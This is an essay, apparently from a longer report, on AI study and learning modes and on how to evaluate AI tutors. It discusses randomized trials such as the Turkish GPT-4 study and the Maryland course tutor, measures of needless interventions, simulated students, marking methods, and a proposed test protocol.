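OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let users choose a mode meant for learning. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a version of ChatGPT that asks guiding questions, gives hints and checks understanding. OpenAI launched it in July 2025 as a set of written instructions to its existing models because it could revise the instructions quickly, and accepted some inconsistent behaviour in exchange. According to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025), a student who asked outright for the answer would get a reminder that working it out is a better way to learn. The student could switch the mode off at any point and ask again.

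Study mode is now available on every ChatGPT plan. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* explains that users can turn it on by typing "@study" and selecting it, though study mode may still sometimes give a direct answer. Parents can schedule hours when a linked teenager's new conversations start in study mode, and administrators at some schools and universities can require it for ordinary conversations. In those cases, someone other than the user sets the purpose, as in a tutoring system.

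*Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) announced Google's version, Guided Learning, a week after study mode. Monash University's *Guided Learning and Deep Research* tells students to select Guided Learning from the Tools menu and name what they want to learn. Gemini then breaks the topic into steps, asks questions and adapts to the replies.

Anthropic first offered a learning mode to universities, and Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reported that the company had extended it to everyone through a menu of styles. Anthropic is now removing that menu. Its *Styles are moving to skills* tells users to find "Learning" in a directory, install it and activate it in a conversation, or to describe the behaviour they want in their standing instructions. That takes more effort than choosing from a menu, and someone who has never heard of the mode is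 unlikely to look for it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, separates two purposes that the other modes tend to combine. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes an Explanatory style, in which Claude does the work and explains its choices, and a Learning style, in which it also asks the user to write small but important pieces of the code. The Explanatory style would suit the owner who wants a working sheet and some understanding, and the Learning style the student.

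Less is known about how people use these modes. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports as many as 70 million ChatGPT conversations a week in which people test their knowledge, but that count isn't limited to study mode. In a trial with more than 300 college students, described in OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), students differed in how much they used study mode even during sessions set aside for it. (Whether such modes improve learning is a matter for controlled trials.)

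A switch respects the user's choice, but it relies on people choosing well when they are least likely to. A student who is stuck and tired can turn study mode off just when the effort would be most useful. Liu and colleagues call changes of this kind "band-aids" and doubt that they can help more than marginally. Study mode can also be on at the wrong time, as when a student asks where the print button is and gets "What have you tried so far?" instead of the answer.

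### Giving the answer with an optional explanation

An assistant can also give the answer first and keep the explanation short or optional. The manager copies =AVERAGE(B2:B13) and leaves, while the treasurer can read the next sentence or ask for more. When the assistant has no good evidence of the user's purpose, this is usually the best default for an adult's request, because it takes almost no extra time for people who want to finish and doesn't require the assistant to guess who they are.

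It fails people who wanted to solve the problem themselves, because once they have seen the formula they can no longer work it out on their own. A follow-up problem can partly make up for this, but only if the user wants one. It also fails people who intend to read the explanation later and never do. If every reply ends with an offer to explain, users will learn to skip it, much as Steyvers and Mayer's simulated users stopped following advice they didn't need.

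The assistant should change the default as soon as the user gives it a reason to, such as asking to be taught. If the treasurer brings the same kind of broken formula a third time, the assistant could fix it and ask, "Would you like to try the next one yourself?" If the treasurer says no, the assistant should not offer again and should keep fixing the formulas.

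## Testing whether the inference and the help are any good

A club treasurer who has an assistant fix every formula may be well served, or may be slowly losing the ability to build a budget. The conversations would look the same in both cases, because each time the treasurer brings a broken formula and gets back a working one. Finding out which is happening requires a test, and whether the help passes can depend on which test is used.

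### Four levels of test

Researchers can test a tutor or an assistant at the four levels in this table. The later levels are closer to what most people care about, but testing them is slower and harder.

| Question | A test with the spreadsheet user | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system identify the true goal or error? | Compare its guess with a goal the user wrote down beforehand | Whether the guess makes the help any better |
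| Does it predict the next action? | Have it predict the user's next edit | Different goals that lead to the same edit |
| Does its help improve the next unaided attempt? | Have the user average another column with blank cells, alone | Whether the improvement lasts |
| Does it improve results later and outside the system? | Check the user's work a month later | What caused the change |

PROUST identified 94% of faults in a test, but such a score depends heavily on which cases the test includes. In *MisconceptDialogue*, small language models had to judge whether a pupil had made a mistake. In one dataset, every pupil had. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on that dataset rose from 55% to 86% when it could read the whole conversation instead of only the last answer. In another dataset, where three quarters of the pupils were right, the extra context lowered its accuracy from 51% to 32%. Longer conversations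 made the models more likely to call any answer wrong, so the higher accuracy on the first dataset didn't show that they had become better at recognizing mistakes.

A model can also be good at noticing errors but bad at naming their causes. Mistral-7B was the best of five models at spotting mistakes in the mixed dataset when it saw only the pupil's last answer. But it was the worst at picking the right misconception from a list of 55, with at most 26% correct, compared with 55% for the best model.

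Predictions of the next action are easier to test, because the log already records what the user did next and nobody has to ask them. Researchers usually test knowledge tracing this way. But the manager with nine months of sales and the owner of the closed shop may both copy their formula to another sheet right after typing it. An assistant could predict the copying perfectly and still not know whether to divide by 9 or 12.

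Testing the user's next unaided attempt, like the measure Roll and colleagues used, at least measures whether the help did any good. It needs a comparison group that got no help, since some users would have improved anyway. The next task can also be too easy. A user who has just received =AVERAGE(B2:B13) can change B to C and get the next column right without understanding why the old formula failed.

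Testing later matters even when the user only wants the work done. If the assistant only changes the manager's 12 to 9, the sheet will be right until October's 400 units arrive, when it will wrongly show 444. Checking the sheet a month later would reveal this error, which a rating at the end of the chat would miss.

### Sixteen possible effects

In a 2016 article on help-seeking, Vincent Aleven and his colleagues drew distinctions that yield 16 possible effects of a help intervention. Four questions with two possible answers each are enough to produce that many combinations (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). For an assistant, they could be:

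- Does the help change how people do the task, or how they seek help?
- Does the change appear while the help is available, or after it has gone?
- Does it appear in the same program, or somewhere else?
- Does it appear on the same kind of problem, or on a new kind?

The Help Tutor changed how students used hints but did not improve their geometry. It therefore worked for some of the 16 effects and not for others, which is why the distinctions between them matter.

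An assistant can have opposite effects on how well users do with it and how well they do without it, as happened in the trials with 1,222 participants. A company that reports only that users do better with its assistant has therefore not shown how they do without it.

### Two assistants with nearly the same success rate

Even the effect on the immediate task takes more than one number to measure. Suppose that in 100 sessions, 60 users would succeed alone and 40 would fail. Assistant A steps in every time, so it reaches all 40 users who would fail, but also the 60 who didn't need help. Assistant B steps in 35 times, reaching 30 of the users who would fail and five who would have managed alone.

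| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 100 | 35 |
| Interventions where the user needed help | 40 | 30 |
| Users rescued | 20 | 16 |
| Needless interventions | 60 | 5 |
| Users misled | 3 | 0 |
| Successes | 60 + 20 − 3 = 77 | 60 + 16 − 0 = 76 |

A's lead in success rate is far too small to justify ranking it first. Reliably detecting a real difference of one percentage point at this success rate would take about 28,000 sessions with each assistant. The difference in needless interventions, 60 against 5, is obvious after a hundred sessions.

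Assistant A has one more success than B but interrupts needlessly 55 more times. A is better only if the extra success is worth those interruptions, which it might be if failure means a wrong dose of medicine. For spreadsheet work, most people would probably choose B.

B misled nobody, but that is only weak evidence that it gave better advice than A. A misled 3 of the 60 people who were doing fine, or 5%. If B's messages were just as misleading, there would still be a 77% chance (0.95^5) that none of its five needless interventions would mislead anyone. The figures do show that B was better at choosing when to intervene.

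A test should also count the people left without help they needed, because an assistant that never spoke would make no needless interventions. B left ten such people. INT-BENCH and DICE both measured needless interventions in simulations. To measure them with real users, a company would have to withhold a random share of the help and see who succeeds without it. If these figures held, 60% of users would succeed when A's help was withheld, and 14% when B's was.

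### Better practice, worse exams

Field trials of AI tutors have become much more common. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers with causal evidence on generative AI in education, up from 20 in a review eight months earlier.

The best-known trial found opposite effects on practice and on exams. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested two tutors built on GPT-4. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had instructions meant to protect learning. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. It ran for four 90-minute mathematics sessions, and access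 to GPT Base, GPT Tutor or neither was randomly assigned.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam that followed, without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed that harm. If students without AI had averaged 30 points out of 100 on both, the results would look like this:

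| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 30 |
| GPT Base | 44 | 25 |
| GPT Tutor | 68 | about 30 |

Students' practice scores improved with GPT Base and improved much more with GPT Tutor, but in the exam GPT Base did harm and GPT Tutor made little difference. Judging either tool by practice scores alone would therefore be misleading. The exam came at the end of the same session, so it measured students' next unaided attempt rather than what they remembered a month later.

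Other experiments have found lasting benefits. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn a new topic with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and the gain was still there a week later. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a textbook to study for an exam, with a financial incentive to do well. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it from the start did better than those who had to read alone first.

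These results may differ because the AI took over different parts of the work. In the Turkish classes, GPT Base could do the mathematics that the exam would test. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent less of their time writing and more looking for information, and the test was about the topic. If this explanation is right, an assistant does most harm when it does the part of the work the person will later have to do alone. Nobody has tested this by varying only which part the AI does.

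Preventing the harm doesn't guarantee a benefit. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where randomly chosen pupils used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial sessions. Khanmigo was set to coach pupils instead of giving them answers. The education journalist Barshay (2026) reported in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that access to Khanmigo did not improve pupils' mathematics beyond what practice on Khan Academy alone did.

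Members of Bastani's group later tested whether adjusting practice problems to each student improved learning. According to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026), close to 800 Taiwanese high-school students learned Python with the same AI tutor, which did not give away answers. Half got a fixed series of problems, and half got problems whose difficulty the program adjusted to their work and their chats. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* reports that the second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the exam. Because both groups had the same tutor, the trial isolates the effect of the choice of problems but can't show whether the tutor was better than none.

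### The Maryland trial and its critic

The University of Maryland wanted to test its own AI study assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their course websites, while the other 15 taught as usual. The 2,379 students took courses ranging from English to biology. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had chosen.

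Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues report in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that students did worse with access to the tutor. (Grace Liu, who led the trials with 1,222 participants, is a different researcher.) In sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor, and recorded participation, which includes quizzes, assignments and discussion posts, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but that estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The estimated loss for students whose parents hadn't been to college was more than twice that for other students.

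But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students who could use the assistant ever did, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most courses had almost no use. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students towards an answer, so the trial hardly tested tutoring. Bartanen argues that such large effects from so little use are not believable on their face.

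A rough calculation supports this. If the whole effect on grades came from the 15% who used the assistant, it must have lowered their grades by an average of 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. An effect that large is implausible because most of these students opened the assistant only a few times.

The effect could have reached the other students in another way. A professor who adds an AI tutor might answer fewer questions or set less online work, or students might take the link as permission to use ChatGPT for everything. The gap could also come from differences between the instructors, who decide how many quizzes to set and usually decide the grades. The trial randomized instructors rather than students, so it is closer to a comparison of 15 instructors with 15 others than of 1,200 students with 1,200 others.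 A few strict graders in one group could produce much of the gap. The researchers paired instructors who taught the same or similar courses, but the instructors in a pair could still grade differently.

The breakdown of students' requests is probably the most useful finding for someone designing an assistant. About 74% asked for information, explanations or solutions, 11% for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% for feedback on the student's own work. An assistant that waits for students to show their reasoning would have helped with few of these requests.

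The university's provost said the study had no clear findings, and the wider release is on hold (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). Students in both groups could also use other AI tools throughout, so the trial compared adding one more chatbot with whatever students already had. It provides little evidence about how using AI compares with using none.

### A correlation from Arizona

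Jing Liu also studied Goblins, an AI maths tutor that helps pupils by text, voice and a shared whiteboard. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay reports that 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in the 2025–26 school year. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all.

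The study can't show that Goblins caused this. Teachers decided which pupils used it and which problems they got, and some never used it. Pupils who finished fifty extra problems in a year may have been keener on mathematics, or had a teacher who was keener on practice. In either case, they would have scored higher even with paper worksheets. The bias could also run the other way, since the district encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling pupils. Comparing "similar" pupils removes only the differences that appear in the school's records.

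Usage was more encouraging than in Maryland. Half the pupils met the target of two problems a week, although only 6% met the more common target of using the program for half an hour a week.

Reports of such studies often convert the result into months of learning, which can mislead. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the Goblins study, equated a gain of 0.11 standard deviations with about three months. The Taiwanese gain of 0.15 was reported as six to nine months, which is two to three times as long, although the gain is only about a third larger. The first gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and the second to about the 56th.

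Accelerate hopes to pay for a randomised trial of Goblins. In *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), it also promises to publish a summary of every evaluation in its series, including disappointing ones. Otherwise, a school choosing a tutor would hear mainly about the studies that went well.

### What simulated students can and can't replace

A trial like Maryland's takes a semester, but a language model can simulate a thousand students overnight. Simulated students also allow experiments that would be unethical with people. In *MisconceptDialogue*, the researchers deliberately gave tutors the wrong diagnosis of a pupil's misconception, a test they considered too harmful to try on real children.

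After tutoring based on the right diagnosis, 76.6% of the simulated pupils solved a new problem, compared with 80.8% after a wrong diagnosis and 78.5% after no diagnosis. None of these differences is reliable. The wrong diagnosis was always of the same broad type as the right one, so the test doesn't show whether a wildly wrong diagnosis would do harm.

The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, so a better one wouldn't have helped them. The simulated pupils may have recovered after almost any sensible explanation, which would be a flaw in the test. Or the model marking the answers may have missed a real difference. The researchers can't tell which of these happened, so it is risky to conclude from the simulation that diagnosis is useless.

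Without tutoring, their simulated pupils kept the misconception and solved only 6.6% of the new problems. Five turns with a small language model then seemed to correct it in about four in five of them. That rate looks too high, since few teachers would expect it from a class of thirteen-year-olds. Xu and colleagues found that models playing pupils also tend to show knowledge they shouldn't have. *MisconceptDialogue* cites research in which teachers found that simulated pupils lacked authenticity and emotional range.

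The largest difference between simulated and real students may be that simulated students always use the assistant. In the Maryland trial, about 85% of the students with access never opened it, an outcome that a normal simulation can't produce.

Researchers can check simulated students against real ones before relying on them. They can give a simulated student the first half of a real student's work and see whether it makes the same mistake the real student made next. They can also compare several tutors on both real and simulated students and see whether the ranking stays the same, which is the more useful check for anyone choosing between tutors. Without such checks, simulation is better for rejecting an assistant than for approving one. An assistant that interrupts a simulated user 60 times when the user is working correctly will probably interrupt real people too, but one that corrects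 80% of simulated misconceptions may correct far fewer real ones.

### How the marking changes the result

The researchers also used three methods to mark the same 2,250 conversations, each of which ended with the simulated pupil trying a new problem. A program that looked for the exact expected answer counted 42.1% as successes, and one that accepted the right number in any form counted 45.8%. A language model that gave credit for paraphrases and sound reasoning counted 81.3%.

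The tutoring behind those figures was identical. The five tutors were only 3 to 7 points apart under any one marking method, so the method affected the scores far more than the choice of tutor did. A company that reports 45% may therefore have a better product than one that reports 80%, if the two used different marking methods.

The generous figure was closer to human judgment. On 100 of the clearer conversations, a majority vote of three people passed 88%, the model judges passed 85% to 89%, and exact matching passed 52%. But the people agreed with one another only moderately, and they were judging whether the pupil seemed to understand. Most of the extra passes, 727 out of 949, went to pupils whose final answer did not contain the right number.

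The right standard depends on the user's purpose. A bookkeeping student who explains that blank months shouldn't count, then miscounts and divides by 8, has learned the main thing, but a manager who does the same takes a wrong figure into a meeting. An evaluator should choose the standard for each kind of user before seeing any results, report results on a second standard too, and have people mark a sample.

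### A test protocol for an assistant

A company could test whether its spreadsheet assistant infers goals well and gives useful help by randomly assigning people to work with or without it, and recording who used it.

1. **Hidden goals.** Each participant gets a private description of what they need, and the assistant sees only the sheet and the request. Several people should send the identical message, "fix this" with =SUM(B2:B13)/12, while one needs the average so far, another the yearly average and a third twelve equal payments. An assistant that always replies with AVERAGE will then fail two of the three. Because people in a test don't behave quite as they do at work, the company should also ask some real users to write down their goal before they start.

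2. **Planted errors.** The evaluators put known faults in the sheets, including different faults that give the same wrong result. Three sales figures stored as text and three blank months both turn 400 into 300. The assistant gets credit for finding the cause, or for asking the question that would reveal it, but not for a lucky repair.

3. **Sessions that need no help.** Many sheets should be correct from the start, roughly as many as in ordinary use. Otherwise an assistant can score well by treating everything as broken, as the models did in the dataset where every pupil was wrong. The results for correct and faulty sheets should appear separately.

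4. **Calibration.** The assistant states a probability for its best guess at the goal, and the evaluators check whether guesses it calls 90% likely are right about 90% of the time. In the earlier calculation, 90% was the point at which guessing became as good as asking, with both worth 8. If the assistant's "90%" is really 70%, guessing is worth only 4, and it will keep guessing when it should ask. Calibration isn't enough alone, because an assistant that always says 50% about two equally common goals is perfectly calibrated and no help.

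5. **Harm rate.** The evaluators count how many correct sheets end up wrong, and subtract the share that people without the assistant spoil by themselves. A clean record needs many sessions to mean much. Zero harmful changes in 35 sessions is compatible with a true rate of about 8%, while zero in 1,000 limits it to about 0.3%.

6. **A delayed test without the assistant.** A week or more later, participants who wanted to learn get a new problem on the same principle, such as averaging exam marks when some pupils were absent. They do it somewhere they can't open another chatbot, or the test will repeat Maryland's problem. For those who only wanted the work done, the evaluators add a new month to the repaired sheet and see whether it still gives the right answer.

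The delayed test needs the most people. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 participants in each group, and detecting one as small as in the Goblins study takes about 1,300. Everyone assigned to the assistant has to take the test, including people who gave up on it after a day. They are the hardest to keep in the study and probably the least satisfied, so leaving them out would make the assistant look better than it is.
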